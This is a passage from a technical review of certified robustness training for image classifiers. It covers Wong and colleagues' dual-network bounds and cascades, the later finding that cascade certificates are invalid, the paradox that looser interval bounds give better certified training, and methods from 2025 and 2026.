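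Wong and colleagues call the complete procedure AutoDual. It generalises Algorithm 1 and goes through the network from input to output. At each operation it creates the dual layer, extends the stored matrices by the new factor, and adds up the contributions of all connections into the layer. It computes activation bounds only where a dual layer needs them, such as before a ReLU. As with Algorithm 1, one pass is enough only if every dual layer is linear, which requires the fixed slope.

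The authors compare this to automatic differentiation, in which software computes the gradient of a whole network from the derivative of each operation. A new type of layer needs only its own dual layer, and the rest of the derivation doesn't change. They provide one for hardtanh, an activation function that limits values to between −1 and 1, by enclosing its graph between straight lines. For tanh, the sigmoid and max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch of an image, they refer to the conjugates in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*. *CAPM* (2024) later developed a dual network for convolutional networks with max pooling.

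The modular bound does not make every kind of perturbation tractable. Wasserstein perturbations move brightness between pixels, and their size depends on how much moves and how far. They fit the general bound in principle, but Wong (2020) calls them fundamentally incompatible with a method that relies on interval bounds for the activations.

### Batch normalisation loosens the bound

Batch normalisation subtracts a neuron's mean over the current batch of images, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. During training, the result for one image depends on the other images in the batch, so the bound does not formally cover batch normalisation. As a heuristic, Wong and colleagues treat the batch's mean and standard deviation as constants. After training, both are constant, so the operation is linear and has an exact dual layer.

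Batch normalisation loosens the bound at the next ReLU. Suppose a neuron's value lies between 2 and 4 for every allowed perturbation of an image, and the batch has mean 3 and standard deviation 1. Without normalisation, the neuron is always active and needs no relaxation. After normalisation, its range is −1 to 1, so it is unstable, and at input 0 the triangle relaxation allows outputs up to ½ although the ReLU outputs 0. The learned shift could move the range back, but in general normalisation centres pre-activations near zero, where the relaxation is loosest. Wong and colleagues found that normalisation may help training converge but makes the bound worse.

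### The single networks of 2018

The experiments used three architectures. The small network is Wong and Kolter's original MNIST design. The large network has four convolutional layers, with 32, 32, 64 and 64 filters, and two layers of 512 neurons. The ResNet has four residual blocks, with 16, 16, 32 and 64 filters.

| Dataset | Network | ReLUs | Parameters | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
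| MNIST | Small | 4,804 | 166,406 | 74 s |
| MNIST | Large | 28,064 | 1,974,762 | 667 s |
| MNIST | ResNet | 82,536 | 3,254,562 | 2,174 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Small | 6,244 | 214,918 | 48 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Large | 62,464 | 2,466,858 | 466 s |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 107,496 | 4,214,850 | 1,685 s |

Training took 60 epochs, or about 28 hours for the CIFAR-10 ResNet. That network has 17 times as many ReLUs as the small one but took 35 times as long per epoch. Depth probably explains the difference, because each additional hidden layer needs its own set of random projections. Wong and his coauthors described their networks as more than ten times larger than any in earlier work on certified robustness. They also acknowledged the irony of putting "scaling" in the title of a paper that stops at CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide.

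All the results below come from training with 50 random projections:

| Dataset | ε | Network | Clean error | Robust error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Small | 1.37% | 4.99% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | Large | 1.08% | 3.67% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Small | 14.87% | 43.10% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Large | 12.61% | 45.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Small | 38.91% | 52.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Large | 31.28% | 46.59% |
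| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | ResNet | 31.72% | 46.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Small | 72.24% | 79.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Large | 80.56% | 83.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | ResNet | 71.33% | 78.22% |

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the best bound fell from 5.82% in the original paper to 3.67%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the ResNet lowered the best bound to 46.11%, from 80% in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*. That paper only verified existing networks, so much of this improvement probably comes from training on the bound.

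At 8/255, the perturbation size usually used to test attacks on CIFAR-10, the guarantee had little practical value. The ResNet misclassified 71.33% of the unperturbed images, while random guessing among the ten classes would misclassify 90%. The best network trained on PGD examples had a 53% error under the attacks known at the time, but there was no proof that a better attack would not raise it.

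For perturbations limited in Euclidean length, the CIFAR-10 bounds at radius 36/255 were 53.73% for the small network, 49.40% for the large one and 48.04% for the ResNet. Wong and colleagues chose this radius to give the ball the same volume as the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255, but their formula gives 36/255 only if each pixel counts as one input. With three colour values per pixel, it gives about 63/255, so the test was easier than they intended.

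### Larger networks helped only modestly

The large CIFAR-10 network had ten times as many ReLUs as the small one, and at a radius of 2/255 its robust error bound was 6.16 percentage points lower. The ResNet took 3.6 times as long per epoch as the large network and lowered the bound by another 0.48 points. At the larger radii, the large network had a worse bound than the small one on both datasets.

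Wong and colleagues also varied width and depth separately on MNIST at ε = 0.1. The wide networks have two convolutional layers with 4k and 8k filters, followed by a layer of 128k neurons. The deep ones have k convolutional layers with 8 filters and then k more with 16.

| Network | Clean error | Robust error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Wide, k = 1 | 2.27% | 6.51% |
| Wide, k = 2 | 1.55% | 5.46% |
| Wide, k = 4 | 1.33% | 4.94% |
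| Wide, k = 8 | 1.32% | 4.79% |
| Wide, k = 16 | 1.36% | 5.27% |
| Deep, k = 1 | 1.78% | 5.28% |
| Deep, k = 2 | 1.28% | 4.37% |
| Deep, k = 3 | 1.15% | 4.20% |

Widening the network improved the bound less and less and eventually made it worse, which the authors attribute to overfitting. Adding depth worked better. Even the network with k = 2, which had narrow layers, beat every wide one.

They mainly attribute the limited gains to over-regularisation. Even in large networks, the penalty ε‖ν_1‖₁ leaves many filters at zero, so part of the added capacity goes unused. The penalty grows with ε, which fits the large network's poor results at ε = 0.3 and 8/255. But looser bounds in deeper networks could have the same effect, and the experiments do not separate the two causes.

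### Cascades

If one network leaves capacity unused, several networks might share the work. Wong and colleagues train such a cascade in stages:

1. Train a network on the robust loss.
2. Remove every training example whose prediction it can certify.
3. Train the next network on the remaining examples, and repeat.

At test time, the networks run in the same order, and the cascade returns the prediction of the first one that has a certificate for its own predicted class. If none has one, the output is "no certificate", and the cascade promises nothing about that input. (The printed pseudocode reverses both tests, so that it would keep the certified examples and return uncertified predictions.)

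The paper reported these errors for cascades:

| Dataset | ε | Network | Clean error | Reported robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Small | 3.13% | 3.13% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | Large | 3.18% | 3.42% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Small | 33.64% | 33.64% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Large | 35.24% | 41.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Small | 39.35% | 39.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Large | 36.08% | 38.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | ResNet | 35.93% | 36.41% |
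| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Small | 71.71% | 71.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Large | 79.14% | 79.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | ResNet | 70.77% | 70.95% |

The cascade's reported robust error is lower than the single network's in every row, by almost ten points for the ResNet at 2/255. Clean error is generally higher, because a later network may certify a wrong class for an image that the first network classifies correctly but cannot certify. For the small network on MNIST, clean error more than doubles, from 1.37% to 3.13% at ε = 0.1 and from 14.87% to 33.64% at 0.3. It falls only at 8/255, and only slightly. The main results in the paper's abstract are the cascade figures of 3.1% and 36.4%.

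### Why a cascade's certificate is invalid

Those figures turned out not to be upper bounds on the error under attack. In *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved that a cascade can change its answer within ε of a certified input even when all its networks' certificates are valid.

In an example with one input t and ε = 1, network A predicts class 1 for positive t and class 0 otherwise, so it can certify its prediction only where t is at least 1 away from zero. Network B always predicts class 0 and can certify that everywhere. At t = 0.5, A has no certificate, so the cascade returns B's certified prediction, class 0. At t = 1.2, A has a certificate, so the cascade returns class 1. The two inputs are 0.7 apart, which is less than ε, but the cascade certifies a different class for each.

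B's certificate at t = 0.5 guarantees that B's prediction stays the same nearby, but not that the cascade will still use B, because the attacker controls the input and the input determines which network supplies the answer. A certificate from the first network doesn't protect the cascade either, because an attacker can move an image to a point where that network still predicts the correct class but has lost its certificate. The cascade then uses networks that never trained on images like this one, because the training procedure had removed such images.

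Mangal and colleagues attacked the cascades that Wong and colleagues had released, whose errors differ somewhat from the published ones:

| Dataset | ε | Network | Bound for the best single network | Cascade's reported robust error | Cascade's error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Small | 5.06% | 3.93% | 82.49% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | Large | 4.45% | 3.73% | 86.73% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Small | 43.79% | 34.59% | 92.33% |
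| MNIST | 0.3 | Large | 41.98% | 34.50% | 90.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Small | 53.57% | 43.35% | 49.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Large | 47.35% | 35.13% | 41.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Small | 79.42% | 71.68% | 76.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Large | 83.96% | 79.17% | 82.85% |

On MNIST, the cascades are far less robust than a single network. The paper says that cascades under attack almost always do worse than the best single network's guaranteed error bound, but this is true in only 7 of its 15 cases, all on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the cascades' error under attack stayed below that bound. This doesn't show those cascades are more robust, since a stronger attack might raise the error.

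The test left out the ResNet cascades for ℓ∞ perturbations because the released files contained only one network for each cascade. The theorem still applies to these cascades, so the 36.41% for CIFAR-10 is not a proven bound. The bounds for single networks, including 3.67% on MNIST and 46.11% on CIFAR-10, are unaffected.

Mangal and colleagues also show that weighted voting is a valid way to combine certified networks. Within ε of the input, only the networks without a certificate can change their votes. The ensemble's prediction is therefore safe if the certified votes for the winning class outnumber the certified votes for any other class plus all the uncertified votes. In a constructed example, three networks that each certify 50 of 100 images can together certify 75, if two of the three certify each of those 75 images. The networks have to differ enough to cover more images but overlap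 enough to form majorities, and Mangal and colleagues found this balance difficult to achieve on real datasets.

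## Why training with looser interval bounds did better

Wong and colleagues kept the dual network's bound and looked for ways to run it on larger networks. Later the same year, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) instead trained with the much simpler interval bound propagation (IBP) in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. IBP's bounds are usually very loose on ordinary networks, yet training with them gave higher certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN than more sophisticated methods. Certified accuracy is the share of test images with a certificate for the correct class, or 100% minus the robust error bound.

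### Training with intervals

IBP moves from one layer to the next with two lines:

ℓ_{i+1} = [W_i]₊ max(ℓ_i, 0) − [W_i]₋ max(u_i, 0) + b_i

u_{i+1} = [W_i]₊ max(u_i, 0) − [W_i]₋ max(ℓ_i, 0) + b_i

Here [W]₊ and [W]₋ are the positive and negative parts of each weight, so W = [W]₊ − [W]₋. The first layer has no ReLU before it, so its input bounds are x − ε and x + ε. Suppose two neurons have pre-activations in [−1, 3] and [1, 2], and the next layer computes twice the first output minus the second. After the ReLUs, the intervals are [0, 3] and [1, 2], so the result lies between 2·0 − 2 = −2 and 2·3 − 1 = 5.

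If we describe each interval by its midpoint m and radius r, computing the bounds takes two matrix products per layer, Wm and |W|r, compared with one for an ordinary prediction. As in Algorithm 1, we apply the vector c to the last weight matrix before bounding the margins, then use the lower bounds in place of J in the cross-entropy loss.

Because the bound depends on the weights and not only on the function they compute, training can make it tighter. These two networks both compute |t| for t between −1 and 1:

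max(t, 0) + max(−t, 0)

2·max(t, 0) − max(t + 1, 0) + 1

The true range is 0 to 1, but IBP gives 0 to 2 for the first network and −1 to 3 for the second, so training on interval bounds favours weights like those of the first. Jovanović and colleagues cite a theorem by Baader, Mirman and Vechev that networks with interval certificates can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. In principle, then, adapting a network to intervals need not limit which continuous functions it can approximate.

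Gowal and colleagues stress that this adaptation requires a suitable loss and schedule. Jovanović and colleagues use a version that starts training with the ordinary loss, then raises ε from zero and gradually shifts the weight to the interval loss.

The table compares the best single networks of Wong and colleagues with interval-trained networks from CTBench, a library and benchmark for certified training by Mao, Balauca and Vechev. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reproduces the CTBench figures used here.

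| Dataset | ε | Dual network (2018), clean | Dual network (2018), certified | IBP (CTBench), clean | IBP (CTBench), certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.92% | 96.33% | 98.87% | 98.26% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 85.13% | 56.90% | 98.54% | 93.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 68.28% | 53.89% | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 28.67% | 21.78% | 48.51% | 35.28% |

The interval-trained networks are far ahead at the larger radii and only slightly ahead at the smaller ones. Part of their lead comes from years of improvements to interval training and from the networks' larger size. The CIFAR-10 network has 17.2 million parameters, about four times as many as the 2018 ResNet.

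Gowal and colleagues also trained on a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and 64 × 64 pixel images, which the dual network had never been scaled to. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) lists their result at ε = 1/255 as 15.96% clean accuracy and 6.13% certified accuracy.

### The paradox under equal conditions

Jovanović and colleagues trained the same networks with five different bounds and certified each one with the bound used in its training. They call the better results from looser interval bounds the paradox of certified training. The five bounds were IBP; CROWN; the fixed-slope relaxation, which they call DeepZ; CROWN-IBP (R), the variant with intervals for the hidden layers; and hBox, which uses intervals for unstable neurons but tracks stable neurons exactly.

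Tightness was measured on a normally trained MNIST network by plotting the percentage of test images each method could certify as ε rose from 0 to 0.07. The area under this curve is 0.73 for IBP and 3.00 for the fixed slope, so on average over that range IBP certifies about 10% of the images and the fixed slope about 43%.

The other columns give certified accuracy after training, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10:

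| Bound | Tightness | MNIST, convolutional | MNIST, dense | CIFAR-10, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 74.0% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 57.0% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | 70.5% | 24.3% |
| Fixed slope | 3.00 | 69.8% | 64.2% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | 57.3% | out of memory |

The convolutional MNIST network gives the strongest evidence. Jovanović and colleagues repeated the comparison with other initialisations, learning rates, optimisers and amounts of training data, and IBP's lead over the fixed slope stayed between 16 and 19 percentage points. On the dense network it ranged from 0.2 to 15.2 points. The 74.0% for the dense network is the best of ten IBP runs. Their mean was 70.7%, practically the same as the single result for CROWN-IBP (R). On CIFAR-10, IBP training ran for 3,200 epochs, while fixed-slope training ran for 240 and used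 random projections.

The paradox largely disappears at small radii. At ε = 0.1, training with the fixed slope reached 94.9% on the convolutional MNIST network, compared with 94.6% for IBP. On the dense network, it reached 92.5%, compared with 89.5% for IBP, and also had better clean accuracy (98.3% against 94.8%). The question is therefore mainly why tight bounds fail when ε is large.

### What perfect training would achieve

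Jovanović and colleagues prove that if training always found the best weights, a tighter bound would give certified accuracy at least as high as a looser one. If bound A is tighter than bound B on every network, then A certifies at least as many images as B does with the weights that are best for B. The best weights for A do at least as well.

The theorem applies to hBox, which is always at least as tight as IBP. The interval-trained convolutional network reached 86.8% when certified with hBox, but training with hBox itself found only weights that score 83.7%. Since better weights exist, the shortfall must come from the training process.

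The theorem doesn't apply to the fixed slope, because neither the fixed slope nor IBP always gives the tighter bound. On the interval-trained network, the fixed slope certifies only 12.4% of the images. (The paper's table swaps the headings for CROWN and DeepZ, as its main results show.) On the network trained with the fixed slope, IBP certifies 0.4%. Tightness on a normally trained network is therefore weak evidence of which bound will be tighter after training, and no one has shown that any weights would let the fixed slope reach 86.8%.

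### Over-regularisation

Wong and colleagues mainly attributed the limited gains of their larger networks to over-regularisation. Huan Zhang and colleagues, who introduced CROWN-IBP in 2020, also suspected that tighter relaxations regularise too strongly. An over-regularised network should perform badly on clean and attacked images as well as in certification.

The convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.3 fits this explanation poorly:

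| Bound used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 95.9% | 89.7% | 86.8% |
| Fixed slope | 92.5% | 87.0% | 69.8% |

Training with the fixed slope produced a network that resists PGD almost as well as the IBP network but is much harder to certify. Its accuracy is 2.7 points lower under attack, and its certified accuracy is 17.0 points lower. It resists PGD on 17.2% of the images without having a certificate for them, compared with 2.9% for IBP. A stronger attack might show that the network is not robust on some of that 17.2%. Over-regularisation fits the CIFAR-10 results better, because there the fixed-slope network is also less accurate on clean images, at 36.5% against 39.8%.

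Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, argue nearly the opposite, that intervals regularise more strongly than tight bounds and that large radii require this extra regularisation. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, their five-layer network reached 54.92% clean accuracy with IBP and 65.43% with DeepPoly, which is equivalent to CROWN.

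### Jumps in the loss

Gradient descent works best when small changes to the weights cause small changes in the loss. Some of the tight bounds don't have this property. Consider a network with one input t between −1 and 1, one adjustable number w, and the output

max(t + w, 0) + 1.

For w between −1 and 1, the neuron is unstable and the true minimum is 1. When w is at most zero, CROWN uses the lower line z = 0 and gives the correct bound of 1. When w is just above zero, it switches to z = ẑ and the bound becomes w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w rises past zero, and the gradient on either side does not reflect this. CROWN-IBP (R) has the same jumps because it uses CROWN for the final bound.

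hBox jumps for another reason. Let the output be max(t + w, 0) − max(t + w, 0), which is always zero. While w is below 1, both neurons are unstable, and hBox treats them as independent intervals from 0 to 1 + w. The lower bound is −1 − w, which approaches −2. At w = 1 both neurons become stable, hBox tracks them exactly, and the bound jumps to zero. IBP continues to give −2 because it never detects the cancellation, so its loss has no jump here.

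To test whether jumps harm training, Jovanović and colleagues widened every interval in IBP by a fixed amount, then made somewhat tighter versions that contained jumps. At one setting, the widened intervals gave 80.0% certified accuracy on MNIST. A tighter version with few jumps gave 81.8%, and one with many jumps gave 57.0% on average, with large differences between runs. Tighter intervals can therefore improve training despite a few jumps, but many jumps can make it much worse.

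None of this explains the result for the fixed slope. Jovanović and colleagues prove that fixed-slope bounds, like IBP bounds, are continuous in the weights.

### Sensitivity to the weights

Jovanović and colleagues instead attribute the fixed slope's weakness to its sensitivity. They shift the first layer's weights by δ in the direction of the gradient and write the output bound as a function of δ. They define sensitivity as the degree of the polynomials in that function.

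With IBP, the first layer's bounds are linear in δ. Later layers only take weighted sums of these bounds, with fixed weights, and replace negative values with zero, so the final bound is piecewise linear in δ and its sensitivity is 1.

The fixed slope brings in fractions. Suppose a neuron has the pre-activation wt + b, with t between −1 and 1 and w larger than |b|. Then ℓ = b − w and u = b + w. The largest output that IBP allows is w + b, which is linear in w. For the fixed slope, the height of the upper line at ẑ = 0 is

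−uℓ/(u − ℓ) = (w + b)(w − b)/(2w).

The next layer adds many such fractions with different denominators. Bringing M of them to a common denominator can multiply the degree by M, and the slopes of the next layer are fractions of these sums. For a network with M neurons per layer, the authors derive an upper limit of

2 · 3^B · M^(B+1),

where B is the number of hidden layers minus one. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons this is 60,000. The limit assumes the worst case, and the actual bound may be far simpler. CROWN has the same limit because it uses the same upper line. The limit for CROWN-IBP (R) lacks the factor 3^B, since its slopes come from interval bounds.

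A function of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. In a small example, training with the fixed slope stopped at a poor local optimum while IBP reached a better value, even though the fixed slope gave the tighter bound everywhere along the path. This example was chosen from several random networks because it showed the effect best. The fixed slope was also highly sensitive from early in the training of an MNIST network.

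The evidence for sensitivity is weaker than the evidence for jumps, because no experiment varied sensitivity while keeping tightness fixed. In the many modified relaxations tested, reducing one problem usually worsened another, and none of them did better than IBP. On the convolutional MNIST network, the fixed slope did no better than CROWN, although CROWN has jumps as well as high sensitivity.

Sungyoon Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, had offered a related explanation based on the smoothness of the loss. Balauca and colleagues describe Lee's measure of smoothness as how much the loss varies along the path that training takes. Jovanović and colleagues object that the theory assumes Lipschitz continuity, meaning that the loss changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the weights. The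 losses of CROWN, CROWN-IBP (R) and hBox have jumps, so the theory cannot cover them. The loss for the fixed slope has no jumps, so the objection does not rule out smoothness as an explanation in that case.

### Smoothing the loss

If the shape of the loss is the problem, a smoother version of the same loss should allow tight bounds to train better networks. Balauca and colleagues replace the loss at weights θ by its average over nearby weights:

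L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + noise), where the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

The averaged loss has no jumps and is differentiable everywhere, provided that L does not grow too fast. Averaging also makes local minima shallower. If σ is too small, the bad minima remain. If σ is too large, the loss becomes almost flat and the good minima disappear too.

The average has no simple formula, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient in two ways. Policy gradients with parameter-based exploration (PGPE) computes the loss at pairs of weights θ + e and θ − e for many random vectors e, and moves the weights along the directions in which the loss falls. It needs no derivative of the bound. Randomized gradient smoothing (RGS) averages ordinary gradients at a few perturbed weights, and Balauca and colleagues use only two. RGS takes much less computation than PGPE, but it doesn't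 in general give the gradient of the averaged loss when the original loss has jumps, because the gradients on either side of a jump don't reflect the jump.

The table shows certified accuracy for a small three-layer convolutional network trained with ordinary gradients and with PGPE. One exact verifier certified all the networks, so a network trained with loose bounds had no disadvantage during certification.

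| Dataset | ε | IBP, ordinary | DeepPoly, ordinary | IBP, PGPE | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With PGPE, the tighter bound gives better results in all four rows, which supports the view that the loss surface had limited its performance. But IBP with ordinary gradients still does best at the two large radii, and PGPE made DeepPoly slightly worse on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

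On a larger five-layer network, smoothing accounted for most of the improvement over IBP on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP reached 45.36% and DeepPoly reached 53.16% without smoothing, which RGS raised to 54.91%. On MNIST at 0.1, the corresponding figures were 95.82%, 95.95% and 97.15%.

At large radii, RGS did not overcome the paradox. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DeepPoly with RGS reached 25.25%, against 29.12% for IBP. Starting from the interval-trained network and continuing with DeepPoly and RGS gave 29.25%. On MNIST at 0.3, the same procedure raised the result from 87.71% to 88.69%. None of these experiments used the fixed slope, so they test the explanation for the dual network only indirectly.

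These methods require a lot of computation. With PGPE and DeepPoly, one epoch on MNIST took 3.6 hours of GPU time for a network with about 5,000 parameters, and the schedule had 150 epochs. RGS took about one hour per epoch for the five-layer network, or around 70 hours in total, while interval training of the same network took ten minutes. Most of that difference comes from DeepPoly, since RGS only doubles the computation DeepPoly needs. The paper describes the seven-layer networks of current benchmarks as out of reach for this method.

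### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

Most of the leading methods now combine interval bounds with adversarial examples. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the loss on a PGD example and the interval loss. In De Palma's runs on CIFAR-10, the interval loss had a weight of 0.004 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. SABR computes interval bounds only for a small box around an adversarial example instead of the whole ball.

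These training losses are not upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a separate verifier has to produce the certificates after training. De Palma's verifier first applies interval and CROWN bounds to each image. If these fail, it splits the problem into cases for up to ten minutes. Wong and Kolter used the same bound for training and certification, whereas these newer methods train with a loose bound and certify with tighter ones.

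Two papers from 2026 add a teacher, a network trained only on adversarial examples. De Palma's teacher for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had 88.23% clean accuracy and 73.26% accuracy under attack, but the verifier could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. The student has the same architecture and learns to match the teacher, while interval bounds keep it certifiable.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains the student's features (the activations before its last layer) to resemble the teacher's. It compares the teacher's features with a mixture of the student's features on an adversarial example and their interval bounds. Over six runs at 2/255, training with the teacher raised mean clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, it raised clean accuracy by about one point, but the change in certified accuracy was within the variation between runs.

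Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, instead trains the student to give the same class probabilities on an adversarial example as the teacher gives on the clean image, and adds the interval loss separately. In their comparison at 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.20% and CC-Dist 59.80%. De Palma had found features more useful than class scores, but that experiment mixed interval bounds into the scores, which AD-CERT does not do. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might improve their CC-Dist result, and De Palma's own figure for CC-Dist is 64.60%.

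The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy:

| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.87 / 98.26% | 98.54 / 93.80% | 67.49 / 55.99% | 48.51 / 35.28% |
| SABR | 99.08 / 98.40% | 98.66 / 93.68% | 77.86 / 63.61% | 52.71 / 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 99.18 / 98.37% | 98.74 / 93.90% | 78.82 / 64.41% | 54.28 / 35.41% |
| CC-Dist | – | – | 81.55 / 64.60% | 55.13 / 35.52% |
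| AD-CERT | 99.25 / 98.53% | 98.85 / 93.98% | 79.21 / 65.08% | 53.69 / 35.84% |

The 64.41% certified accuracy given for MTL-IBP may be too high. Both 2026 papers take that figure from CTBench, but Balauca and colleagues, who include everyone who wrote CTBench, list 64.41% as the accuracy under attack and 63.24% as the certified accuracy.

Small differences in the table mean little because De Palma tuned settings directly on the test images, as earlier work had done, and this can favour the method tuned most. At 2/255, the newer methods clearly beat IBP, by about nine points of certified accuracy and at least ten of clean accuracy. At 8/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is only 0.56 points higher than IBP's, and the main gain is in clean accuracy.

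SortNet, a network that does not use ReLUs, has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in either paper's comparison, at 40.39%. Its design guarantees that no output changes by more than the largest change to any input, so its neurons need no relaxation.
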